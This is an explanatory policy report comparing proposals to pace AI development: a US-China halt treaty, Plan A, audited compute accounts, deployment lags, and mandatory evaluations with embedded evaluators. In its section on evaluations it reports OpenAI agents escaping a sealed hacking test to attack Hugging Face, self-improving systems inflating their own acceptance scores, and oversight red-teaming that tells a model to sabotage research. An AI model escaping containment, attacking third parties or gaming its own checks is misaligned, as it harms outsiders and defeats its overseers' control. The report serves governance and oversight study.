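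Inspectors would check in person, and with cameras and power measurements, that nobody at the declared sites was training a forbidden model. They could also slow the connections between chips. Training passes much more data between chips than inference (running a finished model) does, so a cluster with slow connections can serve customers but cannot easily train models. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Chips that could reliably report their own use would make monitoring less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

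### Why the draft also bans research

Better algorithms would gradually defeat a cap based on compute alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, two years from now an undeclared cluster of 16 chips could do what 144 chips do today. Sudden advances could undermine the cap faster. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years' normal progress. An entirely different method of building AI might need very little compute.

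The draft therefore restricts five kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI;
- training methods that would work outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The inspectorate would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modeling or robots for particular tasks, could continue as long as it did not advance general AI.

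Each country would enforce the ban at home, and US and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. They admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. This is a serious gap because such research is the most likely to make the compute cap useless.

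They also accept that the ban is controversial. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. A rule covering much of computer science would affect far more people.

### Who inspects, and what follows a breach

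An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. The Council would appoint the head of the inspectorate, and each member could veto the inspectorate's decisions. In an emergency, the head could change the compute thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

If a country suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Council's approval, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But approval requires consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would still have their intelligence agencies and access to everything the inspectorate collected, and the draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers.

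A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions," the draft's term for measures that include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers.

Any member could take such action against another country, member or not, if it had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would also have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues make these terms explicit because they think a clear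 threat deters better than an implied one. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Neither shows how a nuclear power would respond to an attack on its data centers.

### The staged path

The appendix sets out six stages, because Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign the full treaty at once:

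1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking chips and fund research on verification.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
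4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Countries work on making superintelligence safe and on the social and political problems it would cause.
6. They build it, with safety measures in place.

The appendix gives no dates for these stages. A government could support the first two without accepting a cap, since they mostly involve sharing information. But a slow sequence of trust-building measures is hard to reconcile with the warning that automated research could transform AI in months.

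### How Plan A would work

Plan A also begins with chips. Under the plan, the United States and China would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both countries would send auditors to check. They would trace existing chips through customer records and the size and power use of data centers. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. The chips would then go to licensed data centers that the other country could inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

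In *Executive summary*, the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1 describes a temporary worldwide stop to all new training while governments negotiate. Inspectors would probably enforce it by limiting chips to inference. Training would resume once countries had agreed on joint rules, and AI would improve at a controlled pace. A second pause would come in the mid-2030s, when AI could outperform top human experts. According to 80,000 Hours, the economy would still grow extremely quickly in the meantime, and countries would limit growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading compute.

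The joint rules depend on what the plan calls total research transparency. Companies would publish the architectures, training methods and safety techniques used in their frontier research, but customers' conversations would stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the main way the countries would decide what to regulate. If each country can see the other's research, neither has to guess whether its rival is about to start an intelligence explosion.

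Plan A also tries to ensure that nobody gains from breaking the deal. Compute would keep growing during the slowdown, so a race that restarted later might involve ten or even a hundred times as much. Each country would therefore be able to destroy the other's newer data centers, either with remote kill switches or by attacking them in third countries. Kokotajlo's team suggests that the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an attack would destroy hardware without striking the rival's own territory.

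### Length, research and the end of the halt

The draft treaty has no expiry date, whereas Plan A aims to reach superintelligence in about fourteen years. *Introducing Plan A* gives three reasons not to wait much longer. First, arms agreements tend to collapse. For example, Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Second, a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. Finally, chips and algorithms will keep improving until an academic computer can train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not then monitor everyone who owned such a computer.

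Scher and colleagues want research bans to hold back that last problem for longer. They doubt that a short pause would be enough, even with help from AI, because the first human-level systems might not solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and researchers might not be able to trust them. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. However, he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do the work in a few years. Much of the disagreement over how long a pause should last is therefore about whether developers can build expert-level AI that is safe enough to use for alignment research.

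The plans differ most on publication. The draft treaty would make it illegal to publish advances in training methods, while Plan A would require companies to publish theirs. Plan A would also slow improvements in algorithms and rely mainly on adding compute, which inspectors can measure. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's launch thread argues that this is not enough, because open research could reveal an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The commenter would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and put Chinese and US officials in each other's labs. Another participant replies that both governments would then learn of such an algorithm, and each could secretly use it. Publication would make cheating easier to spot but would also give everyone the methods, so it is the better choice only if dangerous AI continues to need large clusters.

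Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt, including years of successful alignment work, expert agreement that the methods will work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Plan A's early stop would end when governments agreed on the transparency rules. Its later pause would last until researchers had solved alignment, so it could continue indefinitely.

### Political will and changes in AI methods

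Supporters of these plans do not expect governments to adopt them soon. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Plan A puts the chance of something like its proposal happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects US regulation to slow Chinese developers too, since they build heavily on US progress. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about the United States acting alone, and estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into a US pause.

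Changes in AI methods could also weaken the caps. Newer models often give better answers when they use more compute on a question, and a limit on training compute does not cover that use. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but would become less effective with delay. Plan A depends heavily on its estimate of what a hidden project could achieve. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about that estimate, and team members had different intuitions about it.

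### Lost benefits, concentrated power and the way out

A long halt would delay any benefits of more capable AI, such as new medicines. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and that the treaty allows research on specific applications. They also argue that no government would accept a 10% risk of human extinction from any other technology. That argument is persuasive to someone who believes the risk is that high, but a reader who puts it at one in ten thousand could reasonably object to decades of lost progress. Kokotajlo's answer depends less on how high the risk is. He expects even today's AI to change society over the next 20 years as much as the internet did, and Plan A would allow much more capable systems.

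Another objection is that the United States and China, through the Council that enforces the draft treaty, could amend the rules for every member and decide who may have advanced chips. Scher and colleagues reply that the Council reflects the power these countries already have over AI, and that a small group can act quickly. The Council could admit other states later. These arguments explain why the two countries might sign, but the arrangement offers little protection to a smaller country that disagrees with both.

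Plan A avoids a single global regulator by having each country regulate its own companies. It would also let more companies and countries catch up with the leaders. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan details how countries would monitor compute and threaten to destroy it, but includes almost nothing on how they would make decisions. Without a procedure for settling disputes, the main sanction would be mutual destruction of data centers. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that deliberately vulnerable data centers could tempt a country to strike or seize them first, especially during a false alarm. He also objects that the plan treats host countries as convenient locations and ignores their interests as sovereign states. He sees more promise in limited cooperation, such as advance notice, crisis hotlines and managed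 access to declared civilian clusters.

A halt might also be very hard to end. Either member of the Council could refuse to relax the draft treaty's limits, even if most scientists thought it was safe to continue. A country that left would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its covered clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face attack if it resumed forbidden work. Scher and colleagues defend these barriers by arguing that one departure could restart the race. Under their conditions for ending the halt, researchers would have to show that safety methods work on superintelligence, even though the treaty would prevent anyone from building systems close to it. Plan A would let researchers test their methods on increasingly capable AI, but doing so would carry some of the risks the draft treaty is meant to avoid.

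## The case for audited accounts of how companies use their compute

Finding governments willing to sign a treaty could take years, but a company could start on its own by publishing audited accounts of how it uses its chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes these disclosures (VCAD) as the first step toward pacing.

Audited accounts would record how companies used their chips, which a chip register does not. They would also make companies' statements about their compute easier to check. For example, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) mentions Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that Meta might move compute from research to inference. Audited accounts would show whether it had done so.

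A week after Lifland's post, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned the idea into a four-step procedure and proposed a use for it. They want companies to shift compute from making AI more capable to serving customers and doing safety research, which they call compute reallocation.

### Logging, sorting and adding up

The company would start by keeping a database of every job on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of job:

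- Research and development: the person responsible, the code and the datasets.
- Inference for customers: the customer's account, the model, the text processed and whether the output feeds into training.
- Inference inside the company: the same details, with links to any AI research jobs that it launched.
- Monitoring: the person responsible, the monitoring model and the job it watches.

Each research entry also links to the jobs and agents it started and to the agent that started it. These links matter most for self-improvement. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to improve a training method. The conversation might take a few chip-hours, and the experiments the agent then launches might take 50,000. An auditor could follow the links from the conversation to the experiments and add up how much research AI agents had started.

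The log would have one large gap, because it would contain no transcripts for customers with zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their text. An auditor could see how much those customers used a model but not what they used it for.

Next, the company converts all its chip-hours to a single unit, such as H100-equivalents, by multiplying the hours on each type of chip by that chip's performance relative to an H100. Dean and Larsen's sample log includes a research job of 96,000 hours on Nvidia GB200s. Each GPU in a GB200 performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, so on that measure the job comes to about 240,000 H100-hours.

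The share of compute a company reports as research depends on which kind of chip performance it compares. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast, which helps when a model is answering customers. A company with 50,000 H100s doing research and 50,000 H200s serving customers would report 50% of its compute as research if it compared arithmetic speed, and 41% if it compared memory speed. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use to convert between chips, which would at least expose a company that changed them between reports.

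The company then sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. People and AI systems would share the sorting. If the AI were the company's own model, an auditor would need to recheck a good sample of its decisions. Anthropic's use of its own models weakens its index of AI-led research for the same reason. The company also estimates its idle compute, which covers spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

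### Publishing the result

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. It would give the shares, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that are not capabilities research. The company would draw these at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

They want companies to publish these accounts where false statements carry penalties. Companies could begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. They expect liability to improve the figures even before audits begin, because a chief executive and board who could be held liable for a false report would want their own staff to check it.

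Publication is the part of the scheme that could most easily be dropped. Lifland would like public reports but considers verification essential and publication less so. A regulator could enforce a cap using confidential accounts. But companies couldn't use those accounts to see whether their competitors had slowed down too, and much of the hope for voluntary pacing depends on their being able to see this.

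### Moving from 66% to 20%

The blog version, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), gives a full breakdown of an example company's compute before and after reallocation.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
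| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Customer traffic counts toward this share when the company trains on the conversations, or on paraphrases of them, because the work then helps build the next model. The blog's caption describes the 2% as part of the 19% for customers, but the shares add up to 100% only if it is separate. The 1% in the last column is the difference between the 20% total and the 19% for research.

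For a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents, a two-week report would cover 168 million H100-hours. A 20% cap would cut capabilities work from about 111 million of those hours to 34 million, which would still be enough to train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example about eight times. A cap on the share also allows the total to grow. If the company expanded to 3.3 times as many chips, 20% of its new total would equal the 66% it started with. A regulator that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to lower the percentage as companies expanded or set the cap in chip-hours.

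Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a tighter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed international agreement.

Others have also proposed reallocation. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, but they would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work if automated research passed a threshold at which severe risks became likely. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a progressive tax on the compute a company uses for internal research, with a hard cap above it and a separate cap on single training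 runs. A tax would let a company pay for research it valued highly, but it would need the same accounts and give the company a reason to label every research job as something else.

### Which rules would need these accounts

Lifland argues that nearly every rule meant to slow AI development needs audited compute accounts, including rules that never mention compute, because a company could obey the rule on the chips its auditors watch and break it on the rest. Auditors therefore have to check that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using any they can't see.

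A law that requires approval before a company trains a large model achieves little if the company trains an unapproved model in another data center. An inspector who reads the application and watches only the approved cluster would miss it. Similarly, if rules require safeguards such as monitoring AI agents, someone has to check that the company has not switched the monitoring off on some of its chips. Such rules usually also require a company without the safeguards to stop training, and someone has to confirm that it has stopped.

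Some rules could be enforced without detailed accounts. Lifland exempts the most extreme rule, an order to switch off the chips, which inspectors could check without knowing anything about the work. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who does not claim to be an expert, thinks a treaty to pause training would probably have to work this way today, with inspectors and satellites confirming that data centers had shut down. Better tools for verifying how chips are used would allow the data centers to reopen.

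A pause that let companies go on serving customers would need only simple accounts. The AI Futures Project suggested such a pause in August 2026, under which all of a company's compute would go to outside customers. An auditor would only have to confirm that the compute was used this way, without sorting research into types. Companies could still prepare by generating training data before the pause began, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

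Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, so a delay to public release can be checked without audited accounts. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count such delays as pacing, because the company's capabilities keep growing during them. A limit on the number of chips a company may hold would require a register of chips, but not a record of how the company used them. The limit would also reduce the compute available to customers, which reallocation is designed to avoid.

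A rule could instead limit the rate of measured progress. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published figures on how its models' perplexity has improved over time and proposed using this as a pacing measure. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Such a limit would avoid arguments over which research counts as capabilities work. However, an evaluator would have to know that the company had handed over its best model, and a company could train a better one on unmonitored chips.

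Lifland's claim therefore holds up well for rules about work inside a company. The exceptions are mostly blunt measures or rules about things the public can already see. The accounts may not need to list every job, however. The AI Futures Project thought that a combination of harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company splits its compute between customers and research. That would cost much less than a complete log, but it would depend on someone knowing the true figures and being willing to report them.

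Lifland also argues that the accounts would be useful even if inspectors could verify a delay to training runs by other means, because they would help to slow algorithmic research. Otherwise, that research could build up into a software overhang during the delay.

### Delaying internal use

A lag on internal deployment would restrict which models companies may use for AI research without limiting how much compute they use. Under the AI Futures Project's version, a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. That is far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has promised or the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants from Congress.

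A long lag would probably reverse the usual order of deployment, giving the public a model before the developer's own researchers could use it. The AI Futures Project thinks this would help society prepare. Its modeling also suggests that, compared with minimum compute shares for customers and safety work, a lag would allow faster progress at first but slow it more once AI became highly capable. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid might accept the rule more readily, since they would expect it to burden companies little.

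VCAD could help verify a lag because every internal inference entry records which model was used. To check Anthropic's promise, an auditor could search the log for any use of a new model in its first 14 days and follow the links to see whether it had launched research jobs. Lifland points out that the auditor would also have to look outside the company's internal systems, because staff might do research with the public version of the model, or with another developer's model, and bring the results back. Exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring would be useful, but each would require the auditor to judge what a model was really working on.

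The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal deployment to reallocating compute, mainly as part of a system in which assessors judge a company's risks. Lifland and Dean replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (posted as elifland and romeo, 2026) that compute caps are about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect over the long term. They think the choice is close enough that supporters should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

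Another option is a freeze, which bars models above a fixed level of capability from AI research. Unlike a lag, which lets the permitted models improve over time, a freeze stops them from improving until someone raises the limit, so a freeze could last much longer than its supporters intended.

### Separating safety research from capabilities research

The hardest part of the accounts is classifying research as safety or capabilities, because much of it makes a model both safer and more capable. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to help train a model, and it became a standard way of making chatbots useful. A project that teaches an AI agent to follow instructions more reliably could reduce accidents and also let the agent do longer research tasks.

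Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they have no crisp definition and many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute that isn't counted as capabilities work.

That is a sensible test for an auditor, but the strict definition, read literally, would put much safety research under the cap, where it would compete for chips with work that earns the company more. A company that had to cut its capabilities share from 66% to 20% might drop the safety projects first. A looser definition would protect those projects but give the company more room to relabel capabilities work as safety research.

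The AI Futures Project's August proposal tried to avoid drawing the line between safety and capabilities research. It would require companies to spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and to publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay for the work alone but share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. The requirement would start at around 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities. Companies could withhold some material, such as code that revealed a model's architecture, and could ask auditors for further exceptions.

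The AI Futures Project expects that companies would keep their best algorithms out of safety research they had to publish, which would make it less relevant to the models that most need it. Any capabilities work published as safety research would reach every competitor, including those in countries without a cap. The Project also considers an alternative without publication, in which auditors estimate how much a company's own models would gain from its safety research and adjust the required share. This would keep the research secret, but auditors would have to make the kind of judgment that publication was supposed to avoid.

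Dean and Larsen's random sample offers a partial check. If 10% of the compute that a company labeled as non-capabilities research were improving capabilities, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabeled project about 96% of the time. If the share were 5%, the chance would be 79% for one report and 95% over two reports. But someone would still have to recognize the mislabeled project from a description written by the company. An auditor who could inspect the code behind a few of the projects would learn much more.

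### How accurate an audit could be

In the last step, an outside auditor verifies the report. Some of the checking is arithmetic. The company with 500,000 H100-equivalents should be able to account for all 168 million H100-hours in a two-week period. If its log adds up to 150 million, the auditor can ask about the other 18 million. A compute register would help by giving the auditor a total that did not come from the company.

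An account whose figures add up to the right total can still have the wrong labels. Even the idle share deserves attention, because 7% of this company's compute would be nearly 12 million hours, almost three times what the example training run needs.

Dean and Larsen do not consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown. A cap would put strong pressure on companies to misreport, and the basic audit would probably not withstand it. A company could leave work out of the log, describe it falsely, classify capabilities research as something else, or have the work done on compute outside its accounts. Chips that belong to no declared company are a separate problem. Executives might lie, or a group of employees might deceive their own leadership. Staff under pressure to meet a target might also gradually stretch the categories without deliberately lying. Dean and Larsen would require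 companies to state explicitly that they are not using outside compute or misclassifying research.

Larsen and Dean argue that additional measures could limit an audit's error to about 6% even under strong pressure. This figure is a projection, and nobody has measured it in a real audit. It depends on companies building the extra controls and on auditors getting enough access to use them. Larsen and Dean also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal, so the 6% is best treated as a target.

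How much the error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is six percentage points of all the company's compute, a company that reported 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%, or 30% more than it declared. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be about 21%. An audit with either error could confirm that a company had come down from 66%, but one with the larger error would be a poor basis for fining a company that reported 19% under a cap of 20%.

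Leicht doubts that limits on inputs such as compute will work well alone. He thinks they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but calls them "fairly easy to game." He would combine them with safety standards that a company must meet before it continues and with limits on the speed of progress. If the 6% estimate held up in practice, it would address part of his objection, but it would not help with research that an auditor sees and misunderstands.

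Auditors would also need more access than AI companies have usually given. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what people could verify now or in the near future. That is plausible where a company opens its logs and code, but a company with trade secrets will be reluctant to do so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that companies are already showing this reluctance by giving embedded evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised.

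The closest model for the terms of an audit is OpenAI's agreement of November 16, 2026, with four outside assessors, which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on their task, the assessors can see source code, training data, unreleased models and monitoring systems. They are studying alignment and safeguards, not auditing compute. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

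Similar terms could work for VCAD, since an auditor could publish the shares and the likely error without revealing what any experiment was about. The 30 project descriptions would be harder to agree on. The schedule would also need a different kind of team, because Apollo has four months for two reports, while Dean and Larsen suggest a new report every two weeks.

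## The case for mandatory evaluations before and after each self-improvement cycle

Audited accounts could show how much compute a company's AI agents use to build its next model, but not whether those agents can be trusted with the work. Supporters of mandatory evaluations want a company to determine whether a new model can be trusted before using it for AI research, and to check the model's results before building on them.

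Anthropic moved toward this position during 2026. In June it called for qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A government agency could then block a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators inspect an aircraft before it goes into service. By November Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Assessing the risks at this earlier stage matters a great deal for self-improvement.

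### Why a test at release comes too late

A model can do harm before any customer has used it. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of the sealed environment where they were taking a hacking test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

When a model does AI research, testing it late also leaves more to undo. If staff use a model for ten weeks before its release, a failed release test would keep it from customers, but the company would already have ten weeks of its code, training data and experimental results, and might be training the successor on them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that flaws that reach a trained model may go unnoticed and are expensive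 to fix because the developer has to retrain it. A company could also keep its best research model in-house indefinitely and never face a release test.

### What starts a new cycle

Companies change their tools and training methods every week, so a self-improvement cycle has no natural beginning. A rule therefore has to specify what triggers an evaluation, which could be elapsed time, compute used or measured capability.

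A fixed schedule is the easiest to enforce. If a regulator required an evaluation every 90 days, it would only have to check the dates. But as research speeds up, more progress happens between evaluations. If METR is right that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, 90 days now contains about as much progress as 180 days did before.

A compute trigger would count the chip-hours a company spends on capabilities research. If the limit were 500 million H100-hours, the 500,000-chip company in the previous section would face an evaluation about every nine weeks while it spent 66% of its compute on capabilities, and about every 30 weeks after it cut that share to 20%. The trigger would give companies a reason to slow down, but it would depend on audited accounts and, like the draft treaty's cap, would loosen as algorithms improved.

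Measured capability tracks the actual worry most closely. Amodei has suggested capability checkpoints, under which a model that shows a certain ability must meet set alignment standards before its developer goes further. Holland & Knight give the example of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities autonomously at a certain success rate. But someone has to keep measuring, and a company that wants to avoid an evaluation could test less often. Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Respondents doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for it, and one said that the more concrete the line, the less it had to do with an intelligence explosion.

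These triggers fail in different ways, so a rule should use all of them and act on whichever comes first. It should also require an evaluation of every newly trained frontier model before its first use in capabilities research, even if no scheduled evaluation is due.

### What to test, and what to compare

Tests before a cycle should cover the model's research ability, its behavior when unsupervised, and the company's security. To test research ability, evaluators could give the model engineering tasks it has not seen, with a fixed compute budget, and compare its results with its predecessor's.

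Security matters because anyone who stole a copy of the model could use it as an automated researcher without following any rules. Even a company that looks for security weaknesses can have many of them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems by the end of November.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a behavioral evaluation, proposed by Chan and colleagues, called oversight red-teaming. A company tells an AI system to subvert the company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its monitoring detects the attempt. This tests the company's defenses without waiting for a model to attempt subversion unprompted, but it provides less evidence about how often a model would do so.

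Higher scores after a cycle are poor evidence of a better model. Pu and colleagues cite work in which a system's own acceptance scores rose while its answers became less correct by an outside measure. If a system can revise the criteria by which it judges its changes, a gain may only mean that the test got easier. Comparing the model before and after the cycle therefore requires tests that neither version could alter. Evaluators should also repeat the safety tests, because even harmless additional training can weaken a model's safeguards.

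Testing whether the cycle has made the improvement process itself more powerful is harder. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, in which evaluators start two copies of the same system, let one improve itself by the old procedure and the other by the new one, give both the same budget, and compare the results. Their survey finds that existing studies of this kind focus mainly on capability gains and much less on whether people can still constrain and correct the system, so a regulator would have to ask for tests of both.

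The rule must also state in advance the penalty for failing an evaluation. The leading developers already test their models, and thezvi doubts that a legal duty to do so would change much without consequences. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own, so a company can produce paperwork just to comply with the law. The simplest penalty is to bar the model from capabilities research, but not safety work, until it passes. A serious failure after the cycle should also stop the training run that depends on the faulty work.

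### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who receive only a finished model cannot see how the company made it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed, as the first of three steps, that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the model. Government supervisors who work inside large banks are a precedent. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts."

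His next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. These could cover training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Such an agreement needs government help, because US courts can treat a deal between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. Holland & Knight note that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

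Anthropic has done the most to carry out the first step. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies were already business partners and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should serve as an embedded evaluator for a developer with which they do other significant business.

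METR is a more independent choice. Since mid-October, six of its staff have had access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, under terms described in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot forbid METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in predefined categories.

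Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI in September. A few weeks later, the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. In November, OpenAI honored part of the pledge through an agreement with four assessors. But evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them, and a dispute like this could make staff more cautious.

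Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI have promised less. In late September, they joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator," according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and a company could meet it without letting anyone observe a model's training.

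Progress on the other steps consists mostly of written proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the idea of common standards into principles for US legislation, including compulsory embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement. As progress on international coordination, he cited a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Comprehension audits

Embedded access would also allow evaluators to test the people who approve an AI system's work. In a 2024 statement, scientists meeting in Beijing said that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the person giving it does not understand the work. Under Anthropic's definition, for example, Claude can "lead" a task while a person supervises it and approves the output, but the definition does not require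 that person to understand what Claude did.

The proposed remedy is a comprehension audit. Auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. They study it without telling the team, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed as it developed. The team may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers.

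The team must know some subjects better than others:

- It needs a deep understanding of the design, the behavior of the software and the process it followed.
- It needs good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results.
- It need not explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

The team passes if at least one person present can answer adequately on every important point. If a gap is in a less important part, or was left by a colleague who has moved on, the team gets a conditional pass and a deadline. The team fails if there is a serious gap in an important part. The company must then pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions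 stay in force during the appeal.

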